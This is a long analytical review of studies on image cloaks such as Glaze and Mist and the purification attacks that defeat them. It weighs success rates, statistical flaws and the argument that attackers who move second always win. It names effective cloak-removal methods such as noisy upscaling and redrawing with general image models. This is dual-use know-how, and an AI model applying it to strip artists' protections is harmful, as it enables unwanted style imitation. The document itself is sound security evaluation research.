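Glaze's developers raised a similar objection in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023). They ran the attack's own code on works by two living artists, Karla Ortiz and Kim Van Deun, and two historical painters with smooth surfaces, Ivan Shishkin and Ivan Aivazovsky, and found many artefacts in the resulting imitations. They attribute this to the precision needed to restore a smooth surface. They also rejected the genre measure, because CLIP still labels a very poor Cubist picture as Cubist. They had used that measure in the Glaze paper but say they dropped it in October 2023.

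Shan and colleagues were right about the measure, but their own evidence consists of example pictures from four artists, without scores or ratings. The examples don't include imitations made from cloaked but unpurified files, so a reader can't tell how much protection IMPRESS removed. They also show that IMPRESS blurs uncloaked artworks, but not what a model trained on those blurred artworks would produce. The artefacts in the imitations could therefore come from either the cloak or IMPRESS.

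Cao and colleagues also tried to build a cloak that would survive their attack. They added the inconsistency $r$ to the objective of their rebuilt Glaze, so that the cloak would change the autoencoder's encoding of the image but leave its reconstruction intact. With the most effective weighting, the accuracy after purification fell only from 87.0% to 81.9%. A very heavy weighting ruined the cloak: 77.1% of imitations had the right genre even without purification. The two aims probably conflict, as Cao and colleagues suggest. But they tested only one idea, against an attack they had designed themselves, so the result is weak evidence of what a determined defender could do.

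### Three tools against four attacks

Hönig and colleagues avoided the main faults of the IMPRESS evaluation by including five contemporary artists alongside five historical ones and replacing the classifiers with human raters. They cloaked each artist's 18 images with each of three tools, Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. For each tool, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 once on the cloaked images without an attack and once after each of four attacks, which gave 15 models per artist.

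The simplest attack adds random noise to the cloaked images, which partly masks the cloak without removing it. DiffPure uses a newer diffusion model to redraw each image. Noisy upscaling adds noise, then uses an upscaler to remove it and fill in detail. IMPRESS++ extends the idea behind IMPRESS, steers the generator away from the look of the cloak, and cleans up the generated images.

The table shows the success rate, which is the share of votes for the imitation made from cloaked files over the one made from undefended files. It is averaged over the ten artists and over the questions about quality and style. A rate of 50% means the two imitations received equal shares of the vote.

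| Tool | Ordinary fine-tuning | Added noise | DiffPure | IMPRESS++ | Noisy upscaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaze 1.1.1 | 26.5% | 32.5% | 34.8% | 31.6% | 40.5% |
| Mist | 14.2% | 28.2% | 36.6% | 34.5% | 43.5% |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 16.7% | 25.9% | 28.8% | 30.4% | 44.5% |

Noisy upscaling was the most successful attack on every tool. Under this attack, the median artist's rate was 41% for Glaze, 45.5% for Mist and 44.5% for Anti-DreamBooth. On average, the attack closed about 60% of the gap between ordinary fine-tuning and parity for Glaze, and more than 80% for Mist and Anti-DreamBooth.

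Suppose that the cloak still visibly spoils a share $d$ of the imitations, which raters always reject, and makes no difference to the rest, on which raters split evenly. The success rate is then $(1-d)/2$, so a rate of 40.5% implies that $d$ is 19%. Under this simple model, noisy upscaling reduced the share of spoiled imitations from 47% with ordinary fine-tuning to 19% for Glaze, and from 72% to 13% for Mist.

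Hönig and colleagues call their best results "on average, indistinguishable" from undefended imitation, which is slightly too strong for Glaze. Based on the spread across the ten artists, the 95% interval for Glaze after noisy upscaling is about 33% to 48%, just below the 50% that would indicate parity. The intervals for Mist (35% to 52%) and Anti-DreamBooth (38% to 51%) include 50%. Ten artists are too few to distinguish a small remaining disadvantage from none.

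The complicated attack, IMPRESS++, brought no clear advantage. Compared with no attack against Glaze, it raised the rate on the quality question from 22.2% to 35.4% but lowered the rate on the style question from 30.8% to 27.8%. The pictures became cleaner, but raters found the style no more convincing. This fits the complaint that IMPRESS can damage an artwork while removing the cloak, though the three-point drop could be chance.

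Glaze's developers argued that purification works mainly for famous painters. Hönig and colleagues found no sign of this across the three tools, with noisy upscaling succeeding on average 42.2% of the time for historical artists and 43.5% for contemporary ones. For Glaze alone, the per-artist results give 43.0% for historical artists and 38.0% for contemporary ones. This difference fits the developers' claim, but with five artists in each group it could easily be due to chance.

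One contemporary artist, labelled $A_1$ in the study, remained much better protected than the others. Noisy upscaling reached only 21% against Glaze for this artist, 17% against Mist and 30% against Anti-DreamBooth. Hönig and colleagues link such cases to poor imitation even when the model is fine-tuned on the original images. That can't be the whole explanation, because two equally poor imitations should divide the votes evenly, and raters clearly preferred the one made from the uncloaked originals. Perhaps the purifier removes something that matters to this artist's style, or the cloak survives purification better in this artist's work.

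The attack also took little time. Noisy upscaling took under four minutes per image, and Glaze took about four minutes to cloak one, though noisy upscaling ran on a faster graphics processor. After the main study, Hönig and colleagues tried noisy upscaling on newer versions of two tools, Glaze 2.0 and Mist v2, and report that neither gave better protection. Both checks rely on example pictures from one artist with a cartoon-like style.

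### Picking the best of four

An imitator can try several attacks and keep the most convincing picture. Hönig and colleagues simulated this by selecting, for each prompt, the one of the four attacks that raters judged most successful. Averaged over both questions, the success rate of this best-of-four selection was 54% for Glaze, 55% for Anti-DreamBooth and 58% for Mist. They note that the undefended control had only one attempt, but still describe the Glaze results as indistinguishable from it for most artists.

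Parity in this comparison is 80%, not 50%, as long as all raters would rank the attacker's four pictures and the control in the same order. The actual study used random seeds so that raters would not keep seeing the same control picture. If each attack faced a different control of equal quality, the attacker would lose only when all four of his pictures lost, and would win in

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 \approx 94\%$$

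of cases. The reported rates are far below both values.

The same votes were also used to choose one of the four pictures and to measure its success. A picture that happened to get generous raters was more likely to be chosen, and their votes then counted towards the result. If five raters answered two questions about each picture by tossing a coin, the most popular of the four would win 66% of its ten votes on average. The per-artist results suggest that the choice combined both questions, because the best-of-four rate on a single question is sometimes lower than the rate for one attack alone. For $A_1$ and Mist, for example, the best-of-four rate on style was 18%, compared with 22% for noisy upscaling.

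Picking the best of several attacks can push the attacker's share of the votes past 50% even when the attacks are clearly inferior. The four attacks on Glaze won an average of 35% of the votes. If each vote independently had a 35% chance of going to the attacker, picking the best of four attacks with ten votes each would give a rate of 51%. The reported rate of 54% is only slightly higher, so it doesn't show that the imitations were as good as undefended ones.

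In a fairer test, one group of people would choose the best of the attacker's four pictures and another group would judge it. The control should also be the best of four, since an imitator working from the originals would discard failures too. Until someone runs that comparison, the rates for noisy upscaling alone, between 40.5% and 44.5%, are the better measure of how well the attack works.

### Glaze 2.1 and the loss of detail

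In a note on the study, the Glaze team confirmed that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on version 1 of the tool and some effect on version 2.0. They released version 2.1 with what they call short-term changes to counter the attack, and report that it protects better than earlier versions. They support this with example images of detailed photographs, highly textured art, and art with smooth gradients or flat colour, but give no scores or ratings.

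The team first tested version 2.1 against their own implementation of the attack, then added results from the attackers' code. They concede that the attackers' code produces better images. Their initial tests therefore used a weaker attack than the published one, which can easily happen when a defender must rebuild an attack from a description.

Their main objection is that the attack destroys part of the artwork. The added noise hides the finest detail, and the diffusion model replaces it with generated detail that may differ from the original. An attacker who removes more of the cloak this way also loses more of the original brushwork. According to the note, the damage is worst in faces, textured art and high-contrast art. Smooth, flat styles lose little, so they are more exposed to the attack, especially if the base model can already reproduce them well, as with anime and cartoons.

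The same developers had found the opposite for IMPRESS, which was weakest on smooth art. Both observations may be correct, because the attacks work differently. IMPRESS adds another small change to the cloaked picture, and even a slight error shows on a smooth surface. Noisy upscaling replaces the surface altogether, and a model can reconstruct a flat blue sky more easily than a patch of thick paint. A cloak's resistance to one purifier is therefore a poor guide to its resistance to another, even for the same kind of art.

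Hönig and colleagues tested whether the purifier damages artworks by showing raters two original works by each of six artists, untouched and after noisy upscaling. Raters preferred the purified version in 50% of votes on quality and 48.3% on style, so they saw almost no damage overall. But the test covered only 12 artworks, so it could have missed serious damage to a few textured ones. It also compared artworks rather than imitations from models trained on them, and small losses may matter more after training.

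Texture may affect an artist's protection in two opposite ways. Kang and colleagues found that cloaks protect textured artworks less well than smooth ones when nobody purifies the files. If Glaze's developers are right, purification does more damage to textured artworks but removes protection more easily from smooth ones. Marta Oldfield's gouaches, with their broad areas of flat colour, would then lose their protection more easily. Neither group measured how texture affects protection after purification.

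### Removers trained on the tool's own output

Noisy upscaling applies the same process to every cloak, whereas *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) trains a remover on images cloaked with the publicly available tools. According to the University of Cambridge, where Foerster is a PhD student, LightShed first checks whether an image carries a known perturbation, then uses what it has learned from public examples to reconstruct that perturbation and remove it.

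LightShed detected 99.98% of images treated with Nightshade and flagged no untreated ones. These figures measure detection, not imitation, and Nightshade is a poisoning tool, which has a different purpose from a cloak. Detection can even help an artist if a company uses it to leave every protected picture out of its training set, as she wanted. It harms her only if the protection can then be removed and a model trained on the cleaned pictures can imitate her.

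Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed also works against Glaze and other tools. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) later found that it failed against Mist, using a version trained for Mist that LightShed's developers had supplied. In more than 85% of comparisons, raters preferred pictures from a model trained on clean images to those from a model trained on LightShed's output. One of LightShed's authors also co-wrote this study, so rivalry probably doesn't explain the result.

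*BridgePure* (2024) describes a related attack that needs only a small set of originals to train the remover. An attacker could get these if Oldfield had posted five or ten gouaches before she started cloaking.

Those leaked gouaches would help an imitator even without a purifier. DreamBooth needs only three to five pictures, so he could fine-tune on the leaked ones and ignore the cloaked files. To find out what the purifier adds, a tester has to compare three models: one trained on the leaked originals alone, one on the originals and the cloaked files, and one on the originals and the purified files. The purifier matters most if the leaked works are unsuitable for the imitation, for example because they are early landscapes and the imitator wants to copy the harbour paintings.

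### General image models as purifiers

Pleimling and colleagues tested whether attackers still need specialised removers. They gave protected images to ordinary image-to-image models, which redraw a picture according to a written instruction, and told them to remove noise. The models ranged from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to FLUX and OpenAI's GPT-4o image generator. Nobody had trained or adapted them for this task, so the attack isn't adaptive by the earlier definition. But Pleimling and colleagues tried eight versions of the instruction and, in their tests of individual protection schemes, report results for the most successful one.

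One paper presents eight case studies of six protection schemes and concludes that such schemes give a false sense of security. Only three of the case studies test a cloak, and all three use Mist, which dates from 2023. Four others deal with watermarks or face manipulation, neither of which involves fine-tuning. The last tests SIREN, which marks images so that the output of a model fine-tuned on them can be traced back to them. After FLUX had redrawn the training images, the share of generated pictures that the test could trace fell from 100% to 1.6%.

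Pleimling and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DreamBooth on 19 Van Gogh paintings cloaked with Mist. They compared FLUX with INSIGHT, a purifier that uses photographs of the cloaked images as a guide. They then used CLIP to assess whether the generated pictures matched Van Gogh's style.

| Training images | Van Gogh ranked first | Van Gogh in top three | BRISQUE (lower = better picture) |
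|---|---|---|---|
| Cloaked with Mist | 0.0% | 1.3% | 60.9 |
| Purified with INSIGHT | 0.7% | 48.2% | 29.2 |
| Purified with FLUX | 4.1% | 74.6% | 22.7 |

FLUX does better on every measure, but the comparison has no control fine-tuned on the uncloaked paintings. If imitations from those paintings also reached about 75%, FLUX would have removed the cloak's entire effect, but if they reached 95%, some protection would remain. The 4.1% in the first column is also hard to interpret, because CLIP may rarely rank Van Gogh first even for a good imitation, and the base model had already learned Van Gogh's style before the test began.

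Purification with FLUX changed the paintings considerably. It lowered their PSNR against the originals from 25.9 to 19.6 decibels, so the typical pixel error doubled from about 5% to 10% of the brightness range. This fits the claim by Glaze's developers that purification removes detail from textured art. CLIP could apparently still recognise the style, though a person who knows Van Gogh's brushwork might judge differently.

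The other two case studies use photographs of cats instead of art and compare the general models with noisy upscaling and LightShed. Pleimling and colleagues cloaked 100 cat pictures with Mist, divided them into 20 groups of five, and trained a new word for each group by textual inversion. Fifteen people then compared pictures made from clean training images with pictures made from cloaked or purified ones. Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote decided the result.

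In over 80% of pairs, raters found the cats generated after GPT-4o purification more appropriate to the prompt than those generated from clean images. In a second study, six raters also preferred the GPT-4o versions to those from noisy upscaling and LightShed in 87% to 100% of pairs, depending on which question they were asked about the cats. A powerful purifier can therefore produce better training images than the originals, so a success rate above 50% is possible even without selection.

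But the raters judged whether the result was a good cat, not whether it was a particular cat or looked like a particular artist's work. A model that polishes every picture in the same way could do well on this question and still erase an artist's style. If GPT-4o turned Oldfield's harbours into glossy illustrations, an imitator would get attractive pictures that no longer look like hers. Testing whether style survives would require questions about style, like those Hönig and colleagues used.

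The cat test has a more basic problem, because Pleimling and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between pictures from clean images and pictures from unpurified Mist-cloaked images. The study had only about 20 pairs per treatment, so clean images could have won 13 of 20 without the difference reaching significance. Still, a test that did not detect the cloak's effect cannot show that a purifier removed it. LightShed's poor result may even reflect damage caused by LightShed itself rather than surviving protection.

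Newer models were often better purifiers. In the test on face manipulation, images redrawn by Stable Diffusion 1.5 got past the protection in 63% of cases, compared with 78% for Stable Diffusion 3 and 76% for FLUX. But the older SDXL removed SIREN's mark and one of the watermarks more completely than FLUX did. If the trend holds, attacks on cloaks will improve without any further research on cloaks.

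Pleimling and colleagues also included the purifier in the design of two protections, SIREN and the one against face manipulation. Redrawing still removed SIREN's mark completely, and about 83% of the redrawn faces still got past the face protection. They did not try this with Mist, so the experiment doesn't show whether a cloak against fine-tuning would do better.

Redrawing also restored much of the usefulness of cloaked pictures in the image-editing tests that Zhao and colleagues published in March 2026. But cloaks appear to be easier to defeat for editing than for fine-tuning. When Cao and colleagues tested PhotoGuard, resizing the protected photographs restored edits as well as IMPRESS did on one measure of similarity, and JPEG compression did slightly better than both. On style imitation, the same treatments were much less effective than IMPRESS. A purifier that works for editing may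 therefore leave enough of a cloak to interfere with fine-tuning.

### After purification, half the artworks still pass

Kang and colleagues, whose method PATINA chooses a cloak for each artwork, tested cloaks against purification. They cloaked every artwork at 18/255, the strongest setting in their benchmark, purified the files with noisy upscaling, and then fine-tuned on one artwork at a time. With the best single cloak, 54.0% of artworks still reached the 50% pass mark on CSD, 47.0% on ArtSim and 55.0% on CLIP-IQA.

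Choosing a different cloak for each artwork no longer helped. At 18/255, about 54% of the artworks passed on CSD, the same as with the single cloak. PATINA had predicted that 48% of the artworks would fail under every available cloak. With the cloak predicted to work best, 33.3% of these passed, compared with 73.8% of the others. The prediction is still useful as a warning, but about a quarter of the artworks it classed as safe failed.

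JPEG compression did much less harm. When the cloaks were chosen to withstand it and had an average LPIPS of 0.20, 79.0% of artworks passed on CSD under a uniform cloak and 82.4% under PATINA.

The 54% pass rate after noisy upscaling is based on a lenient pass mark, at which about half of the imitations of an artwork are still usable. The rate therefore may not contradict Hönig and colleagues, who found all the tools easy to bypass.

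The two results can be roughly compared by the share of all imitations that fail. In Kang and colleagues' study, at least half of the imitations failed for 54% of the artworks, so at least 27% of all imitations failed. Under the simple model used above for the success rates, the cloaks in Hönig and colleagues' study still spoiled between 11% and 19% of imitations after noisy upscaling. Kang and colleagues therefore found more remaining protection, but the difference is smaller than the headline results suggest.

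Strength probably explains part of it. Hönig and colleagues used 8/255 for Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, less than half of 18/255. The stronger setting makes the changes much more visible. Even at an average strength of about 10/255, uniform cloaks in Kang and colleagues' benchmark had an LPIPS of 0.225, several times Glaze's standard limit. Many artists would not publish their work with changes of that size. The cloaks also differed, and one of the six that Kang and colleagues tested, StyleGuard, was designed with an upscaler in mind.

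Some of the apparent protection may come from the purifier. Kang and colleagues define their protection score relative to fine-tuning on the untouched original, and their results after purification don't include purified originals. If noisy upscaling alone makes a detailed artwork harder to imitate, their score includes that effect in the cloak's protection. Park and colleagues included purified originals in their tests on faces and found that noisy upscaling removed all of their own cloak's effect at 12/255. Li and colleagues used the same control for StyleGuard on paintings and found that strong protection remained. Fine-tuning on purified originals of the same artworks would show how much of the 54% is due to the cloaks.

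## The argument that the attacker who moves second wins

A cloak that survives every purifier available today may still fail against a later one, because Marta Oldfield's imitator can download her gouaches this evening and train on them in three years. Hönig and colleagues conclude that cloaks are inherently weak because artists always have to act first.

### Three premises and a conclusion

The argument begins with the fact that an artist can't update a cloak once others have saved the image. Oldfield can replace the file on her website, but she can't change the copy on an imitator's hard disk or in an internet archive.

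The attacker chooses his method after he has the cloaked image. He can try every existing purifier and training script, and if they all fail, he can wait for new ones.

The cloak must also be faint, because Oldfield wants visitors to see the painting as she made it. If they can still recognise her style, the file still contains it. A cloak of strength 8/255 changes each pixel value by at most about 3% of the full brightness range. A human painter could learn the style from such a file, so in principle a machine could too.

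Let $\Phi_t$ be the set of methods that exist at time $t$, and $s(\delta,\phi)$ the protection score that a cloak $\delta$ retains against method $\phi$. The protection left against the best available method is

$$p_t(\delta) = \min_{\phi \in \Phi_t} s(\delta,\phi)$$

Attackers keep gaining new methods and can usually still use the old ones, while the cloak $\delta$ stays the same, so the protection $p_t$ can fall but not rise. A test today therefore sets an upper limit on future protection but no lower limit.

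Some ciphers can be proven secure against every future attack. A one-time pad, for example, uses a random key as long as the message, and without that key the encrypted text reveals nothing about the message's content. No such proof is possible for a painting whose style is visible to everyone, so no test done today can certify lasting protection.

The argument does not predict when a cloak will fail, so even a cloak that held for ten years would be consistent with it. Glaze's protection weakened much sooner. In 2023, Shan and colleagues reported a success rate above 85% against adaptive countermeasures, but by June 2024 noisy upscaling could remove much of the protection.

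### The precedent in facial recognition

Hönig and colleagues took the argument from *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021), which examined two tools for cloaking portraits, Fawkes and LowKey. A person cloaks the photographs she posts, and a company collects them to build a recognition system. The cloak is meant to stop the system from recognising her in an unaltered picture, such as one from a security camera.

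Earlier evaluations treated cloaking as a single exchange in which the user publishes and the company trains. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues described it as a game with many rounds, in which users keep publishing, the company keeps collecting, and both can change their methods. If the company discovers a training method that defeats every cloak made before this year, it can train on the older photographs and ignore the new ones, however good the latest cloaks are. This works as long as faces stay recognisable, and a system trained on pictures of someone aged 20 can still recognise them at 30. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues therefore reject the idea of an arms race in which better cloaks would restore lost protection.

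The test of this argument used over 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. Each run cloaked all of one celebrity's training pictures, and the system then had to identify that person in unaltered ones. The runs covered 20 celebrities. An ordinary recognition model misidentified people 8% of the time when their training pictures were not cloaked and 55% to 77% of the time when they were, depending on the cloak.

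Radiya-Dixit and colleagues next simulated a company that adapts to the cloaks. They ran the public tools on pictures of half the celebrities and fine-tuned the model to recognise both the clean and the cloaked versions. The cloaks stopped working, and the error rate for people who used them was no higher than for the average person. The company needed a working copy of each tool, but not its code. A tool could give each user's cloaks a secret random component, so that training on one person's cloaks would not help against another's. The researchers say that designing such a tool is an open problem, and that a company could still defeat it by waiting.

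"Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition" tests whether an attacker can defeat cloaks by waiting for newer models, using models that had not been trained to resist cloaking. The updated version of Fawkes caused a 100% error rate on the model it targeted but failed against two more recent ones, MagFace and a version of CLIP fine-tuned on faces. LowKey worked against MagFace but not against CLIP.

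They also tested whether a user can regain protection by updating. The updated Fawkes cloak had completely fooled one model. When half of a person's pictures carried the original cloak and half the updated one, that model's error rate was only 6%, because the older pictures were enough to identify the person.

The experiments support the claim about adaptation better than the claim about waiting. MagFace appeared in March 2021, a month before the Fawkes update that failed against it, and CLIP appeared in the same month as LowKey. The original Fawkes failed even against models that predated it. These results show poor transfer between models, whatever their dates. In a separate experiment, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested the effect of time more directly by altering images to fool four image classifiers that were state of the art in 2015. The images also fooled other classifiers of that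 period but had almost no effect on much later ones. However, the experiment altered the images that a trained model classified, not the images used to train it.

Imitating a style is also harder than recognising a face. A recognition system only has to place a cloaked portrait closer to the right person than to anyone else, while an imitator has to reproduce Oldfield's colours and brushwork. Her style may also change faster than a face. If she switches from painting harbours in gouache to making woodcuts, her old files will be of little use to someone copying her new work.

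### What recovery costs

An attacker who could recover a style in principle may not make the effort, but the computing time required appears to be short. Noisy upscaling takes under four minutes per image, so it would process Oldfield's 18 gouaches in less than 72 minutes, without the imitator having to supervise it.

Finding a way to bypass the cloaks takes more work than using it. Hönig and colleagues argue that even low-skilled forgers could have bypassed the cloaks from the beginning, since the necessary tools already existed. But the people who combined those tools successfully were specialists. Even Glaze's developers at first built a weaker version of noisy upscaling, so a less skilled forger might have done worse. Once someone publishes working code, though, later forgers don't have to repeat the search.

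How much effort an attacker will put into removing a cloak also depends on what they want. Someone who needs any attractive harbour style for a game can use the work of a painter who doesn't cloak, but someone who wants to sell fake Oldfields has no substitute and will try harder to remove the cloak.

### Whether the style survives purification

The Glaze team objected that noisy upscaling also removes part of the style. If every purifier had this defect, a cloak could protect an artwork permanently by making its finest details unrecoverable.

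But a remover trained on a tool's own output may do much less damage to the image. *BridgePure* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that its remover preserves brushstrokes and avoids the blurred detail left by purifiers that add noise. It also reports that the remover requires only "moderate means", without massive computing resources.

An attacker may not need to restore the cloaked picture. The company in the facial-recognition experiment left the cloaked photographs as they were and changed the model trained on them. Nobody has shown that this approach works as well for style, but it might, so cloaks could fail against future training methods even though today's purifiers damage the pictures they clean.

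Even so, the objection matters to Oldfield now, because if the only convenient purifier turns her thick paint into smooth colour, imitations will lack something her buyers value, at least until a better one is just as convenient.

### How many attackers adapt

Hönig and colleagues assume a forger with reasonable resources who tries several tools. They point out that most forgers already ignore artists' requests not to use their work. This shows that these forgers are willing to do harm, but not that they have the skill or patience to defeat a cloak. The Glaze Project, which develops the Glaze cloak, describes the typical imitators as home users who fine-tune Stable Diffusion on an artist's work. Some may give up after one bad result.

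But an attacker can benefit from new methods without adapting. If the maker of a popular training program adds a step that purifies images, everyone who installs the update gets it, including people who have never heard of Glaze. A new base model can have the same effect if the cloak doesn't transfer to it. The share of attackers who adapt therefore matters most in a cloak's first months or years.

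The attack studies on Glaze show what an attacker can do if he tries, but none of them measures how many real imitators tried to remove a cloak, how many succeeded and how many gave up.

### The case for imperfect protection

The Glaze team says on its website that Glaze is "not a permanent solution". It cites Radiya-Dixit and colleagues on the difficulty of making such a tool future-proof, and warns that a later algorithm may expose art that is protected today. The team wants to protect artists until laws and regulations take effect, which may take years.

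In its reply to Hönig and colleagues, the Glaze team compares its tool with virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters, which are useful even though none comes with a lasting guarantee. A spam filter that stops most junk mail today is worth having even if spammers get around it next month and its makers have to update it. The team expects artists to update Glaze in the same way and cloak their images again.

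The team also stresses that artists are being harmed every day. Its website describes lost commissions, poor copies that damage an artist's reputation, and young people who give up on a career in art. A cloak that works for 18 months could save Oldfield the commissions she would have lost in that time, and she would still have them after the cloak failed.

This case is strongest for artists who must show their work to earn a living. If Oldfield has to keep a public portfolio, she can only choose whether to cloak the gouaches she posts. A cloak that stops some imitators then leaves her better off than no cloak, provided she accepts the visible changes and the time cloaking takes.

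Updating also has some value against an imitator who first hears of Oldfield next year, because he will find the newly cloaked files on her website and may not search for older copies. The second-mover argument applies only to copies that someone has already taken or can still find elsewhere.

### Old copies and false confidence

The comparison with spam filters fails because a filter acts after the spammer. It examines each message on arrival, so an update protects the user from later messages, and spam that already got through does little further harm. A cloak acts before the attacker, and when it fails, every image published with it is exposed at once.

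*Why I attack* (Carlini, 2024) compares the failure of a cloak to a break in a widely used cipher. A new cipher would protect new messages, but anyone who had saved the old ones could read them. Carlini, who co-wrote the study by Hönig and colleagues, calls such weaknesses unpatchable. An imitator can download many cloaked images, wait a few weeks or months for someone to publish an attack, and then train on them.

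Later versions of Glaze cannot protect a picture that an imitator has already saved with the first version's cloak, and many such pictures may exist. VentureBeat reported more than 2.3 million downloads of Glaze by March 2024, when the second version was about to replace the first. That figure doesn't count cloaked images, and some people will have downloaded the tool without using it.

Carlini also sees no reason to delay publishing an attack on a cloak until the developers have patched it. Delay gives the developers of ordinary software time to fix a fault for every user, but with a cloak it means that more artists publish images with protection that researchers already know how to remove. Hönig and colleagues did show their results to the cloaks' developers before publication.

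The other part of the rejoinder is that a cloak can give an artist false confidence, and she may then post work she would otherwise have kept offline. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues make the same point about portraits, and conclude that people who trust a cloak have less privacy than they would have had without it.

Whether a cloak does more harm than good in this way depends on how many people it persuades to publish. Suppose artists cloak and post 100 works, of which they would have withheld a share $w$ if no cloak had existed. The cloak prevents a share $d$ of the imitations that attackers would otherwise make. Without the tool, attackers could imitate $100(1-w)$ works, and with it they can imitate $100(1-d)$. The tool reduces imitation only if

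$$w < d$$

The rough model used earlier to interpret the votes in Hönig and colleagues' study gives a $d$ for Glaze 1.1.1 of 47% under ordinary fine-tuning and 19% after noisy upscaling. On these figures, Glaze would increase imitation by attackers who use noisy upscaling if artists would otherwise have withheld more than 19 of the 100 works. The calculation leaves out what artists gain from showing their work, which may justify some extra risk.

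Neither side has measured $w$. Hönig and colleagues and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues explain plausibly how false confidence could do harm, but they offer no survey of people who posted more because of a cloak. The Glaze team, also without a survey, answers that most or all artists understand that the battle is continuing.

A tool's makers also affect $w$ through what they tell users. The Glaze Project's website describes the tool's limitations and lists IMPRESS and noisy upscaling as known attacks. But the same page also states that cropping, compressing, resizing or adding noise will not break Glaze. An artist who reads only that passage could easily conclude that posting is safe.

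### What Hönig and colleagues wrote

In its reply, the Glaze team described the study's key message as being that people should not develop or release tools that may be imperfect or later break, and that "imperfect protection is worse than no protection at all". Hönig and colleagues made more limited claims.

They wrote that cloaks cannot reliably protect artists, urged the development of alternatives, and asked researchers to test future tools against adaptive attacks, but they did not call for an end to the development or release of cloaks. They also warned that insecure tools "may mislead artists to believe it is safe to release their work", which could leave those artists worse off than if they had been cautious. This warning applies to artists who change their behaviour and does not imply that every imperfect cloak is worse than none.

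The team's summary has some basis. Hönig and colleagues say that widely publicised tools should give users exceptionally high confidence that they work, and argue that artists will always be at a disadvantage. If both statements are true, it is hard to see how any cloak could meet that standard, and a developer might reasonably take this as advice not to release one.

The researchers who built LightShed, the remover trained on the tools' own output, instead see their attack as a basis for better cloaks. TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness* (2025) describes their goal as helping artists and other researchers develop more robust protection. Any cloak they help to build will still have to face attackers who move second.

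### The strongest attacker or the typical one

The two sides would evaluate the same cloak differently. Carlini writes that the only attack that matters is one designed to break the specific defence, so an evaluator should look for the strongest attacker and report what that attacker achieves. The comparison with spam filters implies that the evaluator should instead measure how many people who try to imitate an artist fail or give up.

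Suppose 100 people want to imitate Oldfield, and all could do so from her uncloaked files. Sixty train on the cloaked files as downloaded, 30 use a well-known purifier, and 10 try everything available. The table shows what share of each group obtains a convincing imitation, using invented figures.

| | Ordinary training (60 people) | Known purifier (30 people) | Everything available (10 people) | Successful imitators |
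|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloak A | 10% | 80% | 100% | 40 |
| Cloak B | 50% | 60% | 70% | 55 |

Cloak A stops more imitators in total, but cloak B stops more of the most determined ones. Which cloak is better overall depends on how many people are in each group. If only 20 people used ordinary training and 70 used the purifier, 68 would succeed against cloak A and 59 against cloak B.

An imitator who defeats the cloak can also upload his fine-tuned model for others to download. The outcome then depends on the strongest attacker, even if most people would have failed on their own. A study of deterrence would therefore have to count the people who can obtain a model that imitates Oldfield, as well as those who can make one.

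### Measuring the cost to attackers

An experiment could directly measure how much harder a cloak makes it to imitate an artist. With the artist's consent, researchers would recruit people with different levels of experience in fine-tuning, and give half of them her cloaked files and half her originals. Both groups could search for tools and advice, and would earn a bonus for a convincing imitation. Judges who didn't know which files each participant had received would decide whether the imitation succeeded.

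The researchers would record each participant's working hours, computing time and spending on hardware or online services. Imitation from uncloaked originals also takes time and sometimes fails, so the cloak's effect is the difference between the two groups. Comparing beginners with experts would show how much skill it takes to defeat the cloak.

Measuring the share of attackers deterred is harder, because a paid participant may persist longer than a hobbyist or give up sooner than a commercial forger. The researchers could let participants stop or switch to an uncloaked artist, which would show whether the cloak prevents imitation or moves it to someone else. They could then check the results against model-sharing sites by counting the models that imitate artists who use cloaks and those that imitate similar artists who don't. They would have to repeat the study as new tools appear.

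The available figures cover only small parts of this. Hönig and colleagues report the computing time per image, but their participants judged pictures and did not try to make imitations. Kang and colleagues measure how much computation the artist needs. Finding the best of 54 combinations of cloak and strength by fine-tuning a model for each would take the same computation as 71.7 fine-tuning runs, compared with 0.28 for their method, PATINA. Their figures imply that computing one cloak takes about a third of the computation of one fine-tuning run, but they don't show how much extra work the cloak creates for an imitator.

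Other claims about how much effort cloaks add for imitators are opinions or statements of intent. In ABC News' *Artists are taking things into their own hands to protect their work*, experts say the tools make imitation harder but expect this effect to weaken as AI improves. The Glaze Project keeps its code closed to "raise the bar for adaptive attacks", but does not state how much more time or skill an attack then takes. Closed code did not stop Hönig and colleagues, who needed only the released application. None of these sources measures what share of imitators cloaks deter.
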